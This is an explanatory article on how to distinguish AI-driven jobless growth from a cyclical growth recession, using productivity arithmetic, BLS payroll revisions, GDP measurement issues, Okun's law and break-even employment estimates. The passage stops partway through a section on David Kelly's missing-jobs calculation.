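# How to tell AI-driven jobless growth from a cyclical growth recession in payroll and output data

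## What growth recessions, jobless recoveries and jobless growth are

A growth recession is a sustained period in which an economy's output grows, but more slowly than its long-run trend, so unemployment tends to rise. A jobless recovery is a period after a recession when output rises but employment does not. Jobless growth, the broadest term, is output growth with little or no employment growth, in any phase of the business cycle and for any reason. Output usually means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. Older American writing uses gross national product (GNP), a similar measure.

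The terms overlap, and weak spending can cause any of them, because firms that sell less need fewer people. But jobless growth can also come from automation, which lets firms produce more with fewer people, or from a shrinking supply of workers. A year of rising output and falling payrolls is therefore enough to identify jobless growth but not its cause.

### Growth recessions

The label came out of an argument over whether the United States was in recession in 1969–70. The usual authority on US recessions is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation whose committee dates the peaks and troughs of business cycles. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at incomes, payrolls, the household survey's count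 of employment, consumer spending, sales and industrial production. It weighs depth, breadth and duration together, and an extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weak reading on another, so the 2020 recession counted even though it lasted only two months. The NBER does not use the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the 2001 recession did not meet.

Under this definition, a recession requires a fall in activity, so a slowdown from 4% growth to 0.5% growth does not count, even if it leaves many people out of work.

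The declines in 1970 were small, and Fabricant (1972), in *The "Recession" of 1969–1970*, showed that whether the episode counted as a recession depended on the measure used. By the traditional mix of inflation-adjusted and current-dollar measures, it did not so far look like a recession. By inflation-adjusted measures alone, it was borderline. Compared with the economy's long-run growth, it was fairly clearly a recession, and Fabricant preferred this last view. He proposed defining a recession as a lasting slowdown, across most of the economy, in which the growth of real activity falls below its long-run trend.

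The famous definition therefore covers recessions in general. A few lines later, Fabricant puts "growth recession" in quotation marks and with a question mark, as a possible label for recessions with little or no absolute contraction. He wanted a separate name because his definition would also count the slowdowns of 1966–67 and perhaps 1962, which the NBER had not listed as recessions, and the name would distinguish them from outright contractions. He thought such slowdowns worth naming because growth below trend usually widens the gap between what an economy produces and what it could produce.

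The slowdown of 1966–67 is a better example of a growth recession than the 1969–70 downturn that prompted the label. In a note added in January 1971, Fabricant wrote that later data had removed any doubt that 1969–70 was a recession. Moore (1975), in *Slowdowns, Recessions, and Inflation*, recorded that the 1966–67 slowdown was called a "mini-recession" at the time but was too mild and brief for the NBER's list of recessions.

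*Dating American Growth Cycles* (Mintz, 1972), a companion paper, tried to give analysts a way to date growth cycles. It kept the NBER's traditional definition of a business cycle but replaced "expansion" and "contraction" with periods of relatively high and relatively low growth. Mintz reasoned that an economy swinging between 8% and 2% growth has a lot in common with one swinging between 4% growth and a 2% decline. Every ordinary recession falls inside a low-growth phase, but such a phase can also occur without one.

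Low growth has to be defined against a benchmark, and Mintz tried two. The first was a trend line fitted to the data, but she conceded that the resulting cycles depend on which trend the analyst picks. The second was the average growth rate over a full cycle, which needs no fitted line. She also considered potential output, which seems the most natural benchmark, but rejected it because estimating it leaves so much room for judgement. Almost every attempt to separate automation from weak demand has the same weakness.

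Neither author required jobs to fall, but unemployment drifts up if output grows too slowly to employ a growing and more productive workforce. This can also happen before an ordinary recession. The NBER notes that US unemployment rose from 4.4% in May 2007 to 5.0% in December 2007, when economic activity peaked.

Later usage is looser. The online explainer *What is a Growth Recession?* credits Fabricant with describing an economy that grows so slowly that it loses more jobs than it adds, and it includes structural causes among the possible ones. Fabricant's own definition concerns growth relative to trend. If any fall in jobs during weak growth counts as a growth recession, then job losses from automation in such a period count by definition, and there is no distinction left to test. Fabricant's definition leaves open whether they count.

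### Jobless recoveries

The NBER defines recessions and expansions by the direction of economic activity, not its level. A recession ends in the month when overall activity stops falling, and employment is only one of the series used to judge that. Payrolls can therefore shrink during an expansion or grow during a recession. Moore found that US payrolls kept rising until the autumn of 1974, during a recession dated from November 1973.

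Three US recoveries are called jobless, those that began in March 1991, November 2001 and June 2009. The unemployment rate kept rising for 15 months after the 1991 trough. "Jobless" was a slight exaggeration even then, because payrolls did grow. Gordon (1993), in *The Jobless Recovery*, calculated that they grew 0.8% between March 1991 and March 1993, compared with 7% over a similar period in seven earlier recoveries.

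The term "jobless recovery" fits the recovery from the 2001 recession better than the one before it. The Congressional Research Service (2003), which does research for the US Congress, reported that employment fell by 1.2% over the first 21 months of that recovery. The NBER announced the end of the recession only in July 2003, and according to press coverage cited by the Congressional Research Service, its dating committee disagreed mainly about the odd behaviour of employment. According to Schreft, Singh and Hodgson, the economy did not regain the lost jobs until January 2005. After the next recession ended in June 2009, payrolls fell for another eight months and did not pass their old peak until May 2014.

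The term "jobless recovery" is usually traced to the early 1990s, as in the Chicago Fed's *Comparing Jobless Recoveries* (2010). But a column reposted by Parwaz Radio as *What's the opposite of a jobless recovery?* finds it in use by 1938, when hiring lagged behind the end of another recession. The pattern also predates the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service noted that the recovery from the 1969–70 recession, Fabricant's test case, looked similar.

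### Jobless growth

Rothwell (1980), in *Technology, Structural Change and Manufacturing Employment*, used the phrase "jobless growth" for farming in rich countries, where output had risen for decades while employment fell, and asked whether manufacturing was going the same way. The phrase is often traced to a later source, the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1993*, which called jobless growth "a new and disturbing phenomenon" and helped to spread the term. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1996* listed it among the ways growth can go wrong.

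UNDP used "jobless growth" broadly, to mean that employment lagged far behind output. Its examples included developing countries in 1960–73, where output grew 4–5% a year and employment about half as fast. That definition is easy to meet, because employment grows more slowly than output wherever output per worker is rising, as it is in nearly every economy that is getting richer. UNDP's figures for France in 1973–87 are a stronger example, with output rising 2.1% a year and employment falling 1.0%. The stricter sense of the term, little or no growth in jobs, is more useful.

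Rothwell linked the phrase to technical change from the start. He argued that technical change was a central cause of Europe's unemployment, while other economists blamed weak demand alone. He recalled that US trade unions had similar worries about automation and computers in the 1950s. Faster growth in the 1960s then brought unemployment down, and many concluded that weak demand had been the cause all along.

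### The arithmetic of output and jobs

All these terms describe a gap between the growth of output and the growth of employment, and simple accounting shows what fills the gap. Output equals the number of jobs, times hours worked per job, times output per hour:

Y = N × (H/N) × (Y/H)

where Y is real output, N the number of jobs and H total hours worked. For small changes, growth rates add:

growth in output = growth in jobs + growth in hours per job + growth in output per hour

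The last term is labour productivity growth. The sum is an identity, so it holds whatever is happening in the economy. It is exact for logarithmic growth rates and very close for ordinary percentages of a few points. Statisticians calculate productivity by dividing output by hours, so any output growth that hours do not account for is counted as productivity growth. If output rises while jobs and hours fall, measured productivity must rise. The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) makes the same point about structural change that holds down employment while output expands. A rise in productivity during jobless growth is therefore not separate evidence of automation, because it is calculated from the same output and hours figures.

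If output grows 1.0% and jobs fall 0.5% in a year when hours per job do not change, productivity grows 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5%. The interpretation of that figure depends on how fast productivity would have grown anyway.

| | Trend productivity growth of 1.5% | Trend productivity growth of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Job growth | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| Measured productivity growth | 1.5% | 1.5% |
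| Job growth if productivity had followed its trend | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| Likely reading | Demand is weak | Something has raised productivity and cut jobs |

If trend productivity growth was 1.5%, productivity grew as usual and the economy was in a growth recession. Output had to grow 1.5% to keep the number of jobs steady, but it grew only 1.0%, so employment fell 0.5%. If the trend was 0.5%, output growth of 1.0% should have raised employment by 0.5%. In an economy with 160 million jobs, that would be a gain of 800,000 jobs, but the data show a loss of 800,000. Whatever lifted productivity above its trend accounts for the difference of 1.6 million.

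Every published number is the same in the two columns, and only the trend differs. Analysts can't observe the trend, so they estimate it from past data, which a new technology is likely to make a poor guide.

The table also leaves out some possibilities. Productivity can run above trend for a while without new technology, for instance when firms cut staff and work the rest harder. Jobs can also fall because fewer people are available to take them, in which case neither reading in the bottom row is right. The second possibility is plausible because US labour force growth, like job creation, was close to zero over 2025.

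Even so, the arithmetic shows that very weak job growth doesn't have to mean the link between output and jobs has broken. In Gordon's comparison for 1991–93, payrolls grew about a ninth as much as usual, but output also grew at little more than a third of its usual pace. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that output per job rises 3% over two years in either kind of recovery. If output grows 10%, jobs grow about 7%. If output grows 3.6%, jobs grow about 0.6%. A recovery with roughly a third of the normal output growth can therefore have less than a tenth of the normal job growth, even with the same productivity growth. Unassuming Economist's *The Myth of the Jobless Recovery* describes research by Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prakash Loungani that goes further. They argue that recent recoveries produced too few jobs because output grew too little, and that the usual relation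 between the two never broke.

Rothwell's own figures can be put through the same subtraction. For industry in the nine countries of what was then the European Economic Community, he gave these annual averages:

| Period | Output growth | Employment growth | Implied growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–65 | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| 1965–73 | 6% | about 0% | about 6% |
| 1973–78 | 1% | −1.8% | 2.8% |

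Industrial jobs disappeared fastest when output per worker grew most slowly. If labour-saving technology had been speeding up after 1973, growth in output per worker (the last column) should have risen, but it fell by half, while output growth collapsed. The figures therefore don't show automation accelerating, though weak demand could have hidden a faster underlying trend by depressing measured productivity for a time, as firms kept staff they didn't fully need. This doesn't refute Rothwell, who accepted that demand mattered and also thought European firms were losing sales to technically better competitors.

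### Why the cause matters for policy

Economists sort these causes into cyclical and structural. In the Chicago Fed's account, cyclical unemployment comes from a general downturn. Layoffs rise across many industries, occupations and regions at once, and people find work again fairly easily when the economy expands. In structural unemployment, the old jobs don't come back. Sometimes the change affects all industries alike, as a permanent tax on employing people would. More often it moves work from one part of the economy to another, as when computers made typewriters obsolete, along with the jobs of the people who built them. In practice, economists can distinguish the two by whether the change reverses when demand recovers.

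The distinction matters to central banks because their main tool, the interest rate, works by changing demand. Lower rates encourage households and firms to spend, and if workers and equipment are idle because firms lack customers (economists call this slack), the extra spending puts them back to work. In February 2026, two governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described how AI could interfere with this. One of them, Michael Barr (2026), said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that monetary policy can address a cyclical downturn but not the structural factors behind long-run employment. One of his scenarios was a "jobless boom", in which AI spreads very fast and output and layoffs both rise sharply, though he thought the evidence so far fitted a more gradual path.

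A week later, Lisa Cook (2026) argued in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* that unemployment could rise in a productivity boom without any increase in slack. Rate cuts might then be unable to lower unemployment without adding to inflation, and education and workforce policy might do more good.

In the year with the 0.5% trend, productivity rose by 1.5%. If the workforce did not shrink, the economy could in principle have produced 1.5% more with everyone still employed, but it produced only 1.0% more. Whether the missing half point is slack depends on whether the displaced workers could fill the jobs that extra spending would create. If they could, a rate cut would still help, even though automation started the problem. If they have the wrong skills or the new jobs are elsewhere, the extra spending mostly increases competition for workers who already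 have jobs, and Cook's warning applies. Barr noted that a lasting productivity boost would let activity and wages grow faster without pushing up inflation, which gives a central bank some room. So finding that automation cut jobs does not by itself settle what to do about interest rates, though it does change the odds that a cut would help.

In 1972, critics objected to Mintz that calling a period a low-growth phase would be read as a demand for stimulus and would tilt policy towards inflation. She replied that a classification involves no value judgement, and Fabricant argued similarly that identifying a recession did not show that policy had been wrong. Both were right about the logic, but a central bank still has to act on some reading of the data. If it mistakes structural job losses for cyclical ones, it risks inflation with little gain in employment. The opposite mistake leaves people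 out of work whom lower rates could have helped. Barr warned that policymakers could find it difficult to distinguish structural from cyclical losses in real time, and that some parts of the labour market may be going through structural change while others are not.

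## Checking the payroll and output figures before comparing them

Any error in the figures for output, jobs or hours carries over into measured productivity. The monthly US payroll figures for 2025, as first released, added up to a gain of about 1.2 million jobs. By March 2026, revisions had reduced that gain to about 116,000.

### How the payroll survey counts jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks employers how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. According to its *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with about 622,000 worksites, and the active sample includes about 26% of all nonfarm payroll jobs.

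Decker (2026) explains in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that BLS estimates each industry's employment by applying a growth rate to last month's estimate, rather than simply scaling the replies up to the size of the country. BLS calculates that rate from the worksites that replied both this month and last month. Because each estimate builds on the one before, errors accumulate until the yearly benchmark revision.

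BLS has to estimate jobs at new and closed firms separately, because a new firm cannot enter the sample for at least a year after its first hire and a closed firm rarely answers a survey. BLS first assumes that firms that stop replying grew as fast as the firms that still reply. This wrongly counts jobs at firms that have closed, and those jobs stand in for the uncounted jobs at new firms. BLS then forecasts the remaining difference with its birth-death model, which is fitted to about five years of unemployment insurance records, and adds the forecast to its estimate. Since the January 2026 figures, the forecast has also used the current month's survey results.

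The forecast matters a lot when other hiring is weak. Decker calculated that it made up more than 70% of the private job gains that BLS first published for the year to March 2025. BLS's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a sharp change in trend can cause large forecast errors. For example, if AI let new firms start with fewer employees, a model fitted to the past five years could temporarily count jobs that didn't exist.

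That seems to explain little of the 2025 benchmark revision, since Decker attributed only 14% of it to the model. Most of the rest came from the survey. Employers that didn't reply had different job growth from those that did, and some replies didn't match the employer's insurance records.

### How revisions changed the picture of 2025

BLS publishes three estimates of each month's payroll change, revising the figure as late replies arrive and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. In the ten months of 2025 for which BLS's revision record has both a first and a third estimate, the third was always lower, by an average of 57,000 jobs. *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, puts the mean absolute revision for the year at 53,000.

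Revisions of that size are close to the average since 2003, although the pandemic inflates that average. In 2015–19 the yearly averages ranged from 19,000 to 34,000. Upward and downward revisions mostly cancelled out in those years, but in 2025 every revision was downward. The downward revisions continued into 2026, when the November report lowered the job figures for the previous two months by 135,000.

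Payroll figures also undergo an annual benchmark revision, in which BLS replaces its March estimate with a near-complete count, mainly from unemployment insurance records. In February 2026, BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) lowered the March 2025 level by 898,000 jobs after seasonal adjustment. Before seasonal adjustment, the cut was 862,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average absolute revision of 0.2% over the previous ten years. A year earlier, BLS had cut the March 2024 level by 589,000. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) gives a much smaller preliminary revision of −79,000 for March 2026. The final figure is due in February 2027.

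The table follows job growth in 2025 through these revisions. To isolate their effect, it assumes that output grew 2% throughout.

| Estimate for 2025 | Jobs added | Average per month | Job growth | Implied growth in output per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of first releases | 1,208,000 | 101,000 | 0.76% | 1.2% |
| Just before the benchmark | 584,000 | 49,000 | 0.37% | 1.6% |
| After the benchmark (February 2026) | 181,000 | 15,000 | 0.11% | 1.9% |
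| After a further cut to December (March 2026) | 116,000 | 10,000 | 0.07% | 1.9% |

A government shutdown prevented the usual first release for October, so the first row uses −105,000, the earliest figure BLS published for that month. The last row reflects December's revision from +48,000 to −17,000, recorded in The Big Game Hunter's *Employment Situation Summary* (2026), a repost of the BLS release.

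The February 2026 release cut job growth for 2025 by more than two thirds, from 49,000 jobs a month to 15,000, and did not change the output figures. An analyst using the earlier figure might have described 2025 as a year of slow hiring, depending on how many jobs a month were needed to keep unemployment steady, but the revised figure made it a clear case of jobless growth.

The largest upward revision in the ten years before 2025 was 0.3%, which would now be about 475,000 jobs. If a year with a reported gain of 181,000 jobs were revised up by that much, its growth would no longer look jobless.

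The effect is larger still for the year to March 2025, because the whole benchmark revision falls within it. The revision removed 862,000 jobs from the count, which lowers job growth over that year by about 0.55 percentage points and raises implied growth in output per job by the same amount. That is more than half of the one percentage point of trend productivity growth that separated a growth recession from automation in the earlier arithmetic.

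Decker defends the payroll survey as highly accurate because benchmark revisions rarely exceed 0.5% of employment. That is a fair defence of the survey's estimate of the employment level, but tests for jobless growth use the change in employment. When employment grows by 0.1% in a year, a 0.5% error in the level is five times as large as the change.

The benchmark is also almost no help in finding the month when jobs disappeared, as someone would need to do to link the loss to the release of a particular AI system. BLS spreads the correction evenly over the months since the previous March, which for 2025 meant about 72,000 jobs a month before seasonal adjustment. It then carries the new level forward using the growth rates it had already measured.

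### Why the household survey can disagree

The unemployment rate comes from the household survey, which samples about 60,000 eligible households. This survey counts each employed person once, whereas the payroll survey counts jobs. The household survey also includes farm workers, people who work in private homes, people on unpaid leave and self-employed people whose businesses are unincorporated, all of whom the payroll survey leaves out.

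When a company lays off a designer who then works as a freelancer, payroll employment falls by one and household employment doesn't change. The same happens when someone with two jobs loses one of them. If AI pushes people out of companies and into self-employment, the fall in payroll employment will overstate how many of them are out of work, and household employment won't show that they lost a payroll job. To compare the two surveys, analysts adjust the household figures to the payroll definition. In November 2026 household employment was flat but the adjusted series fell, and Econbrowser suggested that leaving out the self-employed might explain the difference.

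Immigration can also make the household and payroll surveys diverge. To estimate employment from the household survey, BLS multiplies the share of sampled people who have jobs by an estimate of the population, called a population control. If immigration drops faster than BLS assumed, the survey overstates the number of people with jobs. The payroll survey doesn't have this problem, because employers report how many people they pay.

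BLS normally updates the population controls once a year without revising earlier years, which can leave a jump in the series. The 2026 update came with the February figures. MishTalk, a blog critical of the official figures, noted that household employment went from 164.52 million in January to 162.91 million in February, while BLS reported a monthly fall of only 185,000. The new controls accounted for the other 1.42 million or so. Subtracting one published level from the other would therefore wrongly show job losses on the scale of a severe recession.

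Working backwards from the same figures gives a January unemployment rate of 4.28% under the old controls and 4.32% under the new ones. The rates are close because the new controls shrink the employed and the labour force almost in proportion. When the controls change, rates are therefore much safer to compare than numbers of people.

The unemployment rate is noisy too. BLS found only two months between January 2024 and March 2026 in which the change in the rate was statistically significant. The fact that BLS doesn't benchmark the rate doesn't show that it is accurate, because, as Decker points out, there is no fuller count to benchmark it against.

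### GDP, gross domestic income and their average

GDP adds up spending on what the economy produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up what people and firms earn from producing the output counted in GDP, mainly wages and profits. It also includes an allowance for worn-out equipment, and taxes on production minus subsidies. GDI and GDP should be equal because every sale is income for someone. In practice they differ because the income and spending data come from different sources.

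Many economists average GDP and GDI because some of the errors cancel. If jobs are flat while GDP grows 2% and GDI grows 1%, output per job grows 2% using GDP, 1% using GDI and 1.5% using the average. A conclusion that holds for only one of these measures is weak. The average isn't fully independent of the job figures, because early estimates of wages in GDI rely partly on the payroll survey. An error in that survey can affect both the job and output figures.

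The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes three estimates of GDP for each quarter, roughly one, two and three months after it ends. It usually publishes its first estimate of GDI with the second or third GDP estimate. BEA then revises several years of data in an annual update, usually in September, and does a more thorough revision about every five years.

These later changes are bigger than most users of the payroll data would expect. Decker found that annual revisions to GDP since 2004 averaged 0.7% of GDP in either direction, compared with 0.3% of employment for private payrolls. Output figures also take longer to settle. In February 2026, the payroll figures already included a near-complete count for March 2025, while the monthly surveys of retailers and manufacturers that feed into GDP included annual data only up to 2022. So even after the jobs benchmark, revisions to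 output may still close a surprising gap between output and employment.

### How AI distorts measured GDP

Imports are the best known of the problems that AI adds. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes how the US build-out of data centres depends on foreign chips, servers and networking equipment. When an American company buys $100 million of imported servers, investment and imports each rise by $100 million and GDP doesn't change. That is correct accounting, because nobody in the United States made the servers, but it means the investment boom is a poor measure of how much AI adds to domestic output.

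The accounting does go wrong when part of an imported server's value was created in the United States. Nvidia designs chips there and has them made abroad. If $60 million of the $100 million pays for Nvidia's design work (an invented split), GDP should include that $60 million. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argues that GDP omits it because official figures count Nvidia's contribution in imports but not in exports. In 2026, US investment in computers and net computer imports were each about $400 billion, so they almost exactly cancelled out in GDP.

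GDP can also miss chips because it treats them as parts. To avoid counting a component twice, it includes a chip only in the price of the finished product, such as a laptop. If a company installs the chips in its own data centre, it never sells a finished product, so the chips may not be counted. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs tried to correct for this. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, reported their estimate that AI had added $160 billion to "true" GDP since 2022, of which only $45 billion appeared in the official figures.

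Goldman expects the gap between "true" and measured growth to persist. It forecasts that AI investment will add 0.6 percentage points to "true" growth in 2027 but only 0.2 to measured growth, according to *The AI boom hits its 'final stages' as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The estimates depend heavily on method. Morgan Stanley expects spending by the largest data-centre operators to add 0.9 points. BEA (2026) reported significant progress on estimating how much AI production contributes to the economy, which may eventually narrow the range.

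If Goldman is right, measured productivity growth in 2027 will be about 0.4 points too low, which will make weak demand look like a better explanation for weak hiring than it is. But adding the 0.4 points back wouldn't show that AI was replacing workers, because much of the missing output is the value of designing and supplying AI hardware. Counting that value would raise output per job even if no other company changed how it worked.

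Free AI services can make automation look like a downturn, because GDP counts what people pay. It leaves out a free chatbot's value to its users, apart from things like advertising revenue. Suppose someone who used to pay a translator $200 now uses a free chatbot. They still get a translation, but GDP falls by $200 unless they spend the money on something else, and the translator may lose work, so output and employment can fall together. Business use is less of a problem, because if a company uses a free tool to produce more of something it sells, GDP includes the extra sales.

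### How long a small job loss takes to show

Suppose AI removes 20,000 US jobs a month, every month, and payrolls would otherwise have stayed flat. Would anyone see it in the total?

Even with a perfect response rate, a sample gives a slightly different answer from a full count. BLS expresses this uncertainty as a 90% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about nine in ten such ranges would contain the true figure. When BLS first reported a loss of 92,000 jobs for February 2026, the interval ran from a loss of 214,000 to a gain of 30,300, as FRED Blog noted. BLS's *Employment by industry, monthly changes, with confidence intervals* gives intervals for longer periods too. Those for September 2026 are compared here with the assumed loss:

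| Months | Total loss at 20,000 a month | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | ±122,300 |
| 3 | 60,000 | ±168,900 |
| 6 | 120,000 | ±215,200 |
| 12 | 240,000 | ±280,800 |

After a full year the loss is still inside the interval. Waiting does help, because the loss grows in proportion to time and random sampling errors partly cancel. BLS gives no interval beyond 12 months, but if it keeps widening with the square root of time, the loss exceeds it after n months when

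20,000 × n > 280,800 × √(n/12)

which gives n > 16.4, or 17 months. Even then the chance of a statistically significant result is only about even, because the survey could just as easily understate the loss as overstate it. For an 80% chance, the wait is a little over three years.

The loss would show much sooner if it were concentrated in one industry. For the information industry, which includes software publishing, broadcasting and film, the one-month interval is ±15,200, so a loss of 20,000 would exceed it in a single month. That industry lost 120,000 jobs in the year to September 2026, with an interval of ±39,900. The fall is too large for sampling error to explain, but the interval can't show what caused it.

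These intervals cover only sampling error. The mean revision between the first and third releases is 53,000, more than twice the monthly loss of 20,000 in the example. Revisions in both directions tend to cancel over time, but if they all go the same way, as in 2025, a sum of first releases accumulates an average error of 53,000 a month, and adding more months doesn't help. Using third releases avoids this problem, but the benchmark revision can still change the total. The cut of 898,000 for March 2025 equals almost four years of the assumed losses.

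The benchmark eventually removes most of the sampling error because it draws on a near-complete count. A fall of 240,000 jobs between two benchmarked Marches would be clear, but BLS publishes the final count for the second March about eleven months afterward.

No survey can measure what payrolls would have done without AI. The example assumed they would have stayed flat. If they would have grown by 50,000 a month, a loss of 20,000 leaves growth of 30,000, and payrolls never fall at all. The analyst has to compare actual job growth with an estimated baseline, and over n months

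measured shortfall = n × 20,000 + n × monthly error in the baseline + survey error

Survey error grows more slowly than the job loss, so it matters less as months are added. An error in the baseline grows exactly as fast as the loss, so adding months doesn't help. Suppose payrolls grow by 30,000 a month. An analyst who thinks normal growth is 50,000 a month finds 240,000 jobs missing after a year, while one who thinks it is 30,000 finds none missing. After two years they disagree by 480,000. Disagreements of this size are realistic. Estimates of break-even employment growth that Lichtenberg reported in November 2026 ranged from near zero to about 50,000 a month, a spread two and a half times the loss of 20,000 a month in this example.

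## How many jobs a given rate of growth should bring

An analyst can estimate expected job growth from either output growth or growth in the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). Actual job growth can fall far short of the first estimate and still be enough to keep unemployment from rising. Comparing it with both estimates is therefore a sensible first test for distinguishing between weak demand, automation and a shortage of workers.

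### Okun's law

Okun's law, which the economist Arthur Okun published in 1962, is the usual statistical relation between output growth and the change in unemployment. In its growth form it is

Δu = β × (g* − g)

where Δu is the change in the unemployment rate in percentage points, g is the growth of real output, and g* is the growth rate at which unemployment stays steady. The coefficient β measures how much unemployment rises for each point by which growth falls short of g*.

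The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026) estimates β at 0.067 from quarterly US data for 1948 to mid-2022. If annualised growth is one percentage point too low for a whole year, unemployment rises by about 4 × 0.067 = 0.27 percentage points, plus any delayed effect.

That is a small response, and the accounting identity for output and jobs helps to explain it. With employment written as the labour force less the unemployed, the identity becomes approximately

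Δu = labour force growth + growth in hours per worker + growth in output per hour − g

If the first three terms never changed, a one-point shortfall in output would raise unemployment by one point. In practice, firms facing weak demand cut hours and keep some staff they don't fully need, so much of the shortfall shows up as lower hours and productivity instead of job losses. *Unboxing Okun's Relation Between Economic Growth and Unemployment Rate*, which breaks the relation into these parts for 1948–2024, finds that the coefficient depends mainly on hours per worker and output per hour.

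The same identity implies that g*, the output growth rate that keeps unemployment steady, is the sum of the growth rates of the labour force, hours per worker and output per hour. Faster productivity growth therefore raises g*, and slower labour force growth lowers it. If AI added a percentage point to productivity growth just as labour force growth fell by a percentage point, g* would not change and unemployment would respond to output as before, so an analyst who checked only whether Okun's law still held would miss both changes.

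Okun's coefficient is also unstable. For the three years to the third quarter of 2025, the Cleveland Fed's estimate is positive, which is the wrong sign, meaning that unemployment rose slightly more when growth was faster. Estimates from other three-year periods vary a lot. They are usually strongest in recessions and weak in expansions, although some of the recent positive values have no precedent.

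The puzzle mostly disappears when the model includes output growth and changes in unemployment from the previous two quarters. For example, unemployment in the third quarter of 2025 partly reflected weak output in the first quarter. This is a good reason not to conclude that the relation no longer holds, but it is weak evidence against structural change, because a model that uses recent changes in unemployment to predict the next one will partly capture a slow upward drift, whatever its cause.

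### Break-even employment growth

Break-even employment growth is the number of new jobs a month that keeps the unemployment rate constant. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2025) calculates it as

break-even = population growth × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate) × payroll ratio

Population here means civilians aged 16 and over who are not in institutions such as prisons. The participation rate is the share of them in the labour force. The payroll ratio converts employed people, as the household survey counts them, into payroll jobs. For February 2025 the calculation was

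260,000 × 0.626 × (1 − 0.041) × 0.979 ≈ 153,000 jobs a month

Aiming for an unemployment rate of 3.5% instead of 4.2% would have raised break-even job growth by only about 1,000 jobs a month. Population growth matters far more, and it is hard to measure when immigration changes quickly. The Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) found that the choice of population estimate hardly mattered in the 2010s but could change break-even growth by up to 66,000 jobs a month after 2020. Analysts in 2022 and 2023 had population figures that were too low, so job growth looked further above break-even than it was.

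The St. Louis formula holds participation constant over the month. The Chicago Fed instead calculates the trend level of payrolls from the whole population and takes the monthly change, which allows participation to move. Small changes in participation have large effects because they apply to everyone over 16, not only to people added to the population that month. In a population of 270 million, a fall in participation of 0.1 percentage points over a year removes 270,000 people from the labour force. That lowers break-even growth by about 21,000 jobs a month, roughly the size of the AI job loss assumed in the earlier detection example.

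### Why break-even growth may be near zero

The San Francisco Fed estimated in July 2024 that immigration and rising participation had pushed short-run break-even growth as high as 230,000 jobs a month. Less than two years later, Federal Reserve economists Murray and Vidangos (2026) argued in *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* that it could be close to zero. They expected almost no growth in the labour force, which they called unprecedented in recent US history.

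That figure comes from labour force estimates in the Federal Reserve's data for the note. The potential labour force, which leaves out the effects of the business cycle, grew by an estimated 1.13% in 2024 and 0.75% in 2025. It is projected to grow by 0.04% in 2026, with population growth adding 0.15 points and falling participation subtracting 0.11. Break-even growth drops from 57,000 jobs a month at the end of 2025 to 5,000 at the end of 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Does Improved Jobs Growth Signal a Labor Market Turnaround?*, attributes the slowdown in the labour force to ageing and reduced immigration.

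With break-even growth near zero, Murray and Vidangos expected monthly payroll losses to be almost as likely as gains, even in an economy growing at its potential. According to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026), they thought a one-month drop of 100,000 would not be unusual, given the sampling error in the payroll survey.

Potential output growth slows as well. The note puts it at 2.6% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2026, with almost all of it coming from productivity. Output growth of 2% would have been below trend in 2024, and possibly a growth recession, but it is above trend in 2026. An analyst who still uses the 2024 trend will mistake it for a sign of weak demand.

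Other estimates agree more on the direction than on the level. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, used immigration court records to estimate how many people were arriving and leaving. They put monthly break-even growth at about 250,000 jobs at its 2023 peak and −3,000 in the last five months of 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) gives a range of 15,000 to 87,000 for 2026, depending on which immigration forecast is right. Those forecasts have a poor record. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first expected net immigration of 175,000 a month in 2025 and later cut that to 34,000.

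These differences can reverse a conclusion. Cheremukhin and colleagues consider the weak job growth of late 2025 consistent with a balanced labour market, but by the Chicago Fed's estimates, payroll gains were below break-even for 2025 and above it by the second quarter of 2026.

### Kelly's missing jobs

According to Lichtenberg, David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculated that two years of 2.3% growth "should" have added about 155,000 jobs a month, but the economy added only 48,000. Lichtenberg also gives 48,000 as the average for the 12 months to September 2026, so Kelly's two figures may not cover quite the same period.

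Kelly's expectation contains an assumption about productivity, which the size of US payrolls makes it possible to recover. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports 6.9 million unemployed at a rate of 4.0%. That implies a labour force a little over 170 million and, with the St. Louis Fed's payroll ratio, roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The calculation is then:

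- 155,000 jobs a month is 1.86 million a year, or 1.16% of 160 million.
- Output growth of 2.3% less job growth of 1.16% leaves about 1.1%, the trend growth in output per job that Kelly's figure implies.
- Actual gains of 48,000 a month come to 0.36% a year, so output per job in fact grew about 1.9%.

The number of missing jobs depends heavily on that 1.1%. Each extra tenth of a point of trend productivity growth removes about 13,000 jobs a month from the expected figure:

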